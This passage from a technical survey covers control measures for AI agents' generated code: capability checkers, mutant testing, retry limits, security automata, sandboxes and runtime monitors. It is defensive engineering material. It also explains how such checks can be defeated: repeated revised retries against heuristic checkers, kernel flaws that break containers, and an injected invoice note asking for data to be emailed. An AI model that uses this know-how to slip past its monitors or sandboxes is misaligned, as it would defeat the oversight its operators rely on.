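Models can now do much of this work. Cai and colleagues used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help develop Keel and its proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. One proof, that the C code follows its specification, runs to 52,398 lines. Lean checks each proof, so a model's mistake could not make a bad one pass. A valid proof of the wrong theorem would still be useless. People decided what to prove, and they also chose Keel's design.

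An agent's model could similarly write a proof for each script, though Keel doesn't test this. A proof would be unnecessary for an ordinary capability bound, because the checker can compute the bound of a 20-line script itself. It would be more useful when safety depends on the program's own logic. Suppose a script reads file names from an index and removes every name that contains a parent-folder segment. A simple analyser may not be able to show that the filter works, but the model could supply a proof. If the proof fails, the checker rejects the script before it runs.

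### How to test a checker

Most people who deploy a checker for agents won't have a proof that its code is correct, so they need to test it. They should start with small programs whose bounds are obvious, including at least one for each language construct the checker accepts and one for each entry in the capability map. They should also test both versions of the invoice program and compare the whole bound, not only the verdict, since a checker that always reports every capability would also reject the original.

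The next step is to take programs that the checker correctly accepts and add one forbidden operation to each. These altered programs are called mutants. Here are some for the corrected invoice program:

| Change | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Call `post` inside `total` | Reject | The checker doesn't examine every function, or trusts names |
| Pass `post` to a function that calls its argument | Reject | It doesn't follow functions used as values |
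| Call `post` from a property that looks like a plain field | Reject | It misses calls that the language makes implicitly |
| Write to `invoices/` instead of `out/` | Reject | It checks capabilities but not their arguments |
| Rename `save` to `upload` everywhere | Accept | It judges functions by their names |

The last change adds nothing forbidden, so it tests for false alarms. If the checker accepts one of the other mutants, the tester should run it with harmless stand-in tools to check whether it attempts the forbidden operation, because a precise analyser may correctly accept a mutant whose added line can never run.

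Software can generate mutants in large numbers. Cai and colleagues tested Keel on 64 million mutated proofs without a crash, a hang or a memory leak. It also helps to give the same mutants to two checkers and examine each disagreement, though the stricter checker isn't always right.

The third step is to run accepted programs in an isolated environment, record every operation and compare the record with the bound. A single operation outside the bound proves that the checker can miss operations. If the grant had allowed only the operations in the bound, the checker would still have accepted the program, even though it exceeds the grant.

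The recorder must not rely on the checker's capability map. If the map had the earlier error of omitting that `read_file` can also fetch web addresses, a recorder using the same map would log a download as a file read, and the test would miss the error. Recording system calls or network traffic would expose it.

If 3,000 recorded runs show no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such runs would show one. This applies only to programs and inputs like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

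The number of lines of checker code that the tests execute is also a weak measure of how thorough they are. Chen and colleagues examined Syzkaller, a tool that searches for kernel bugs by generating random sequences of system calls. On Linux 5.10, Syzkaller reached code in eBPF's verifier, compiler and runtime, but the bugs it found came from a narrow group of runtime failures. A better measure for a capability checker is how many combinations of language construct and capability the tests cover. The tests should be repeated whenever the language, a library or the map changes, and every miss should become a permanent test.

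### Eight hundred false alarms a day

Even a checker with no misses can be unworkable if a person has to review every rejection. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 programs a day and 10 of them exceed their grants. The checker catches all 10 but also raises false alarms on 8% of the others:

| | Exceed their grant | Stay within it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
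| Rejected | 10 | 799 | 809 |
| Accepted | 0 | 9,191 | 9,191 |

Only about 1.2% of the rejections are correct. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 27 hours a day. A reviewer who sees about 80 false alarms for every real one will probably start approving programs without reading them. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 8% to 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

Sending rejected programs back to the model is more practical. If rewriting clears 95% of the false alarms, about 40 remain for a person to review. The model may also remove the forbidden operation from some of the 10 bad programs, which makes them safe to run. The company should still keep the original versions, because a forbidden operation may be the only sign of a prompt injection.

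### A hundred tries at a 1% chance

Sending programs back gives a bad program more chances to pass. Suppose a heuristic checker, one that looks for signs of danger without computing a sound bound, has a 1% chance of accepting a bad program on each try, independently of the other tries. The chance that it rejects all *n* tries is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Tries | Chance of at least one miss, heuristic checker | Sound checker |
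|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 69 | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 0% |

CARE missed nearly a quarter of dangerous shell commands. At that miss rate, five independent tries would have a 75% chance of getting at least one past the checker.

Real tries are not independent. A checker built from fixed rules gives the same answer each time it sees the same program, so resubmitting an unchanged program achieves nothing. But a model that uses the error messages to revise its program may do much better than chance.

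A sound checker rejects every program that can exceed its grant, so repeated attempts do not make it less reliable. This depends on the trusted base being correct. If the checker has a bug or the map has a wrong entry, each attempt gives an attacker another chance to find it, and the same trick will then work every time.

Limiting retries therefore helps with both kinds of checker. With three tries, the heuristic checker's chance of a miss is about 3%. The limit has to apply across tasks as well, or an agent could get three more tries by starting the same task again.

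## Dividing the work with sandboxes and runtime monitors

The three ways to enforce a grant are static checks, sandboxes and runtime monitors. A sandbox limits the resources a running program can reach, whatever its code contains. A runtime monitor inspects each operation as the program attempts it and can stop the program. Both act while the program runs, so they can use information that a static analyser lacks, such as which file a path leads to. But the program may already have changed something by the time they intervene.

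### The invoice program under each mechanism

Suppose `invoices/` holds three files and `out/summary.txt` still contains last month's total. The static check finds network access in the bound and rejects the original program before it runs, so last month's total stays in place.

A sandbox that allows access to the two folders but not the network lets the program start. The program reads the three invoices and overwrites the summary, then stops with a Python error when `post` can't connect. A monitor stops the program at the call to `post`, but by then the new total is also already on disk.

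In both cases the agent receives an error and may run the whole program again. That is harmless here because the second run writes the same total. If `save` had paid a supplier before calling `log`, the second run would pay the supplier again.

Other versions of the program favour the sandbox and the monitor:

| Version | Static check | Sandbox | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rejects it before it starts | `post` fails after the write | Stops `post` after the write |
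| Calls `log` only if a debug setting is on, and it is off | Rejects it, a false alarm | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Reads file names from an index that lists `../secrets/keys.txt` | Cannot determine what the index lists | Blocks that read | Blocks that read, if it checks the file and not only the path's text |
| Saves a wrong total | Accepts it | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |

The general differences are:

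| | Static check | Sandbox | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the first operation | When the program tries to cross the boundary | At each operation it covers |
| Available facts | Every path through the program, but few actual values | The resource requested | Actual arguments and this run's history, but no other paths |
| Partial effects | None from a rejected program | Possible | Possible |
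| Main cost | One analysis per program | Starting the enclosure | A check at each operation |
| Languages | Those the analyser supports | Usually any | Any, if it works on system calls |
| What users must trust | Checker, compiler, runtime, capability map | Kernel or virtual machine, and the configuration | Monitor, its policy, and whatever sends every operation through it |

None of the three corrects a bad policy, such as a grant that includes network access by mistake.

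### Security automata

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave monitors a standard mathematical form, the security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of steps that a program may attempt, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and step. If there is no next state, the monitor stops the program before the step happens.

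Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, "nothing read" and "has read". In the first state every step is allowed, and reading a file leads to the second. In the second, every step except sending is allowed. The invoice program would go through it like this:

| Attempted step | State before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `list_dir("invoices/")` | Nothing read | Allowed, and the state becomes "has read" |
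| `read_file`, three times | Has read | Allowed |
| `write_file("out/summary.txt", text)` | Has read | Allowed |
| `post("metrics.example", len(text))` | Has read | No next state, so the monitor stops the program |

This policy is looser than the user's grant, because a program could fetch exchange rates before opening the first invoice. ETAS's compiler runs the same kind of machine over every sequence of requests the program might make. A monitor can check only the steps taken so far, so when the program writes the summary, the monitor can't yet detect that `log` comes next. This also limits which policies monitors can enforce, as the comparison with static analysis and rewriting showed.

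Schneider lists several conditions for a monitor to work. The monitor must be able to stop whatever would break the rule. No monitor can guarantee that a user never waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock, but a monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps. The program must also be unable to change the automaton's state or avoid its checks.

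Finally, the policy's author has to identify every way of sending a message or reading a file, including obscure ones. If the author omits one, a monitor will miss it, just as a static checker with a faulty capability map would.

Several automata can run side by side, and the program stops as soon as one of them rejects a step. A company can therefore add a rule about payments without rewriting its rule about files.

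*More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that, besides stopping a program, can suppress an action while the program continues or insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could skip `post` and let the invoice program finish normally, with its total saved and nothing sent. This works because `log` ignores what `post` returns. If a program needed the server's reply, the monitor would have to supply a substitute, and a badly chosen one could make the program's results wrong.

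### Monitors compiled into the program

A monitor that runs as a separate process adds a delay each time the computer switches to it. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, avoided this by merging the automaton into the program's compiled code. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It inserts a copy of the automaton before every instruction.
2. It evaluates the conditions that the next instruction already settles. For example, an addition never sends a message.
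3. It deletes the transitions that cannot apply there.
4. It turns whatever remains into code.

Most copies disappear in the third step. If the tool worked on Python, the relevant parts of the invoice program might become:

```python
has_read = False

def load():
    global has_read
    has_read = True
    return [float(read_file(p)) for p in list_dir("invoices/")]

def log(text):
    if has_read:
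        stop_program()
    post("metrics.example", len(text))
```

`total` is unchanged. The check in `log` is useful only if the rest of the program can neither change `has_read` nor jump past the `if`. In Erlingsson and Schneider's Java version, type safety ensures this, provided the policy also forbids reflection and loading new classes at run time. Ordinary Python doesn't provide this protection, so a compiled-in monitor needs a restricted language for the same reasons a static checker does.

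The slowdown depends on how often the program performs a checked operation. Erlingsson and Schneider's version for Intel processors restricted which parts of memory a program may use, which requires very frequent checks. Three test programs took 1.36, 1.65 and 3.64 times as long as they did without the checks. With a specialised tool for the same restriction, the figures were 1.33, 1.58 and 2.38. These measurements come from a 266 MHz processor, so the ratios may differ on current machines.

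The Java version reproduced the checks in Java's own security manager, and its overhead was not measurably different from the original's. An agent's script is closer to this case because it makes only a few calls to files and servers.

Static analysis can further reduce the overhead of runtime checks, or remove it where an analyser has proved that the program obeys the rule, as in ETAS. Erlingsson and Schneider's tool simplified each check using only the next instruction. They knew a wider analysis would find more redundant checks, but left it out because users would have had to trust a larger and more complex tool. The Intel version already had about 5,000 lines of trusted code.

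They concluded that neither prototype could become a practical tool. Their policy language could not store values such as text, so it was awkward to require that two operations use the same file name. Machine code also doesn't mark where a function call begins, which made it hard to write policies about a program's higher-level operations.

### Monitors for coding agents

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a newer monitor that addresses the problem string analysis left open, where a path begins with `invoices/` but leads to a file elsewhere. The coding agent runs in a sandbox whose only connection is to a broker, a separate program that carries out the agent's requests. The broker works out which file a path leads to, applies the policy to that file, and confirms that the file it opens is the same one. When the broker starts another program for the agent, it generates that program's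 sandbox from the same policy.

Commey measured a median of 4.0 milliseconds for a request that does nothing, so a script that read 1,000 invoices one at a time would spend at least four seconds on the broker. The system also added 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the time it took to start a program. Forty-three of the 46 legitimate operations succeeded, with 8 prompts for approval, but only 4 of the 7 workflows did. Checks like these may be fast enough to use, but strict rules still interfere with normal work.

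Monitors can also withdraw permissions during a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a timeout setting to one source file and then needs to edit a second. The paper's monitor, PORTICO, grants access to the second file on request if a contract written for the task allows it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the access and rejects any later attempt to use it.

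PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended. A version that gave the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. The test confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions. A permission issued for one short script has a similar effect because it ends with the script, so withdrawal matters more in long programs and in agents that keep the same tools all day.

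### Operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and restricted interpreters

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where their boundary lies. Operating-system sandboxes, including containers such as Docker's, share a kernel with everything else on the computer. Virtual machines run a separate kernel. Language runtimes keep the program inside an interpreter or similar software.

Containers share a kernel, and one flaw in it can be enough to defeat a container, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). For generated code, that paper recommends gVisor or Kata Containers. gVisor handles the program's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary process, which slows down programs that make many of these calls. Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine.

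Startup time matters because agents run so many short programs. The table combines figures from the makers of two sandboxes:

| Enclosure | Type | Approximate startup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | Restricted Python interpreter | 0.8 ms | Pydantic's *Monty* |
| WASI | WebAssembly runtime | 16 ms | Pydantic |
| Docker, run locally | Container | 195 ms | Pydantic |
| Sandlock | Operating-system sandbox | 6 ms | Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock* |
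| Firejail and Bubblewrap | Operating-system sandboxes | 30 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 100 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| gVisor | Container with a second kernel | 200 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker without administrator rights | Container | 300 ms | Wang and Zheng |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the differences within each are large. At 50 commands a minute, Docker's 300 milliseconds would add up to 15 seconds, while Sandlock's 6 milliseconds would add up to 0.3 seconds. Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* describes another fast option, called isolates, for JavaScript. Isolates are separate instances of the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and they start in a few milliseconds and use a few megabytes of memory.

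Restricted interpreters start fastest, but each runs only its own language. Monty runs a subset of Python, and as in Starlark, its programs can reach files, the network and environment variables only through what the host supplies. The documentation for Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* still labels the interpreter experimental. A host can add a second boundary by running Monty inside a WebAssembly sandbox, as Willison (2026) did in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*.

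Sandlock combines a sandbox with a monitor. The Linux kernel enforces rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a program may read. A supervisor process enforces rules that depend on values seen only while the program runs, such as the address it is trying to contact. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a database ran at its normal speed under kernel rules. When the supervisor inspected each network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible next to the time an agent waits for a model's reply.

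Sandlock can also hold back a program's file changes until the program exits, then apply or discard them. If `post` failed, the host could discard the new summary and keep last month's. This gives a sandbox some of the benefit of LACUNA's whole-program rejection, but only for files, since Sandlock can't take back a message the program has already sent.

Many people who run coding agents don't use a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, 26 of 68 users (38%) currently used one and 35 had never used one. He recruited people through his professional and university contacts and treats the results as anecdotal. Administrators have also misconfigured sandboxes, and programs have broken out of them, so users should test their own. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 checks for this purpose.

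### Static analysis and small sandboxes together

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (April 2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University present a system that divides the work between static analysis and sandboxes. They apply it to the tools that agents call. An agent chooses a tool by its written description, which may be wrong or incomplete. In their main example, a tool called `write_file` is described as writing text to a file, but it also sends the length of the text to a metrics service, much as `save` does in the invoice program.

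The analyser reads the tool's source code, written in Rust, and produces a summary of its effects. For `write_file`, the summary lists three:

- The path influences a file write.
- The text influences a file write.
- The text influences a network write.

The third line shows the metrics call. But the summary can't include the path of the file the tool will write, because the agent supplies it later. If the user allows writes only in the project folder, a checker working from the summary alone has to reject every call to `write_file`.

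Adam and colleagues therefore have the tool's developer replace the ordinary file-writing function with a sandboxed version. This thin wrapper takes the policy for the current call as an extra argument and blocks writes outside the permitted folders. Each operation has its own small sandbox, so one tool server can handle requests from several users with different policies.

The developer might forget a wrapper or pass it the wrong policy, so the analyser makes a second pass over the code. It looks for effects outside any sandbox and checks that nothing in the tool can modify the policy before it reaches the wrapper. Before each call, the agent's software compares the summary with the policy and blocks the call if the tool has an unprotected effect that the policy forbids. Otherwise it sends the tool both the call and the policy, which the sandboxes enforce.

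Adam and colleagues tested this on an existing tool server for software developers, in three scenarios. Each had a legitimate variant and a bad one:

- **Settings file:** A developer asks the agent to save a key in the project's settings file and to add instructions to the start-up file of the command shell. In the bad variant, the model guesses the wrong folder for the settings file.
- **Proprietary code:** A developer works on an open-source library and a proprietary application using the same tools. In the bad variant, the tools send undisclosed metrics.
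- **Publishing:** The agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. In the bad variant, the file contains a secret key.

They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed the same messages under each form of protection, so differences in the models' answers could not affect the comparison. Each cell gives the result for the legitimate variant, then the bad one:

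| Protection | Settings file | Proprietary code | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed |
| One sandbox around the whole server | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed |
| Static analysis alone | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |
| Analysis with small sandboxes | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |

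The sandbox around the whole server failed in all three scenarios. In the first, it blocked the legitimate request because its fixed policy forbade changes to start-up files. In the other two, it let the data out. Static analysis alone blocked all three bad variants, but it also blocked the legitimate settings request because it couldn't show that the writes would stay in permitted places. Only the combination gave the right result every time. In the publishing scenario, it could hide the file with the key and still let the agent publish the rest of the project.

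These results are preliminary, as Adam and colleagues say. The system's designers chose the six cases themselves, and six are too few to estimate how often the system would fail. The researchers also assumed an ideal source that supplied the right policy for every call, although writing that policy may be the hardest part.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate the benefit of analysis from the benefit of flexible policies, because the large sandbox had one fixed policy while the combined system received a new one for each call. A large sandbox with a policy for each session might have done better, but the researchers didn't test one. The metrics call is the clearest evidence for static analysis. A developer who doesn't disclose such a call is unlikely to put a wrapper around it, but the analyser still finds it.

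Extending the method to Python or JavaScript tools would be harder and would probably cause more false alarms. The tool server also has to prove it is running the code the analyser examined, or the summary can't be relied on. A sandbox can still stop a task halfway, so Adam and colleagues suggest grouping the calls for one request into a transaction, so that either all the changes take effect or none do.

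Their summaries could also improve the capability map for agents' programs. If the entry for `write_file` had been computed from the tool's code instead of copied from its description, it would have included both file writing and network access.

### Choosing where to enforce each rule

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock around the principle that each rule belongs at the earliest point where the system can decide it soundly. If no point qualifies, Sandlock refuses the operation. The same principle works when a static checker is one of the options:

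1. **Before execution, settle whatever the program's text determines.** This includes which capabilities the program can use, constant file names and server addresses, and rules about order that hold on every path. Reject programs that use language features the checker can't follow, unless the task needs them.
2. **At the operation, check facts that don't exist earlier.** Examples are the file behind a path, an amount read from an invoice, and the list of people who can open a shared document, which CaMeLoT leaves to CaMeL. Use the static check to confirm that the program has no way around the runtime check.
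3. **Enclose every program, even one that passed.** The sandbox limits the damage if the checker or the capability map is wrong. It also controls what a capability bound leaves out, such as memory and running time, and code that the checker can't read.
4. **Ask a person when the policy doesn't settle the question.** Someone has to decide whether to widen a grant, or whether to allow an irreversible action whose details came from an untrusted source.

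Suppose the user now wants a bigger invoice job. The invoices are scanned documents, some are in foreign currencies, and one has a note asking for the total by email. The rules divide up like this:

| Rule | Where to enforce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only `rates.example` for exchange rates | Before execution | The address is a constant in the program |
| Send nothing to `rates.example` that depends on an invoice | Before execution | A monitor has only one run and can't compare it with others |
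| Read only files that are really in `invoices/` | At each read, through a folder handle | A name may be a link to another folder |
| Keep the text-recognition program, written in C, away from other files | Sandbox | The checker can't analyse it |
| Stop after one minute | Sandbox | The bound doesn't limit running time |
| Email the total to the address in the note | A person | The user never named this recipient |

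The second rule may cause a false alarm. If the program requests rates only for the currencies that appear on the invoices, its requests depend on private data, and the checker will reject it. The model can rewrite the program to fetch every rate in one request.

Programs that rely on runtime checks should do the uncertain work first. If the job reads and validates all the invoices before it writes or sends anything, a bad link stops it while there is nothing to undo. A static checker can require this order, and a sandbox that holds back file changes can cover some of the remaining failures.

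Questions for a person should also come before the program starts, where possible, so that it doesn't sit half finished waiting for an answer. There should be few of them, because, as Adam and colleagues point out, users tire of constant permission prompts and may not understand what a given command will do. Commey's system shows the reviewer the actual file or operation, not just the name the agent gave. An approval works once, expires after ten minutes, and becomes invalid if the agent changes the request or the file it refers to. For the invoice job, the question should therefore give the full email address, the total and the invoice that contained the note, and a yes should cover only that message.
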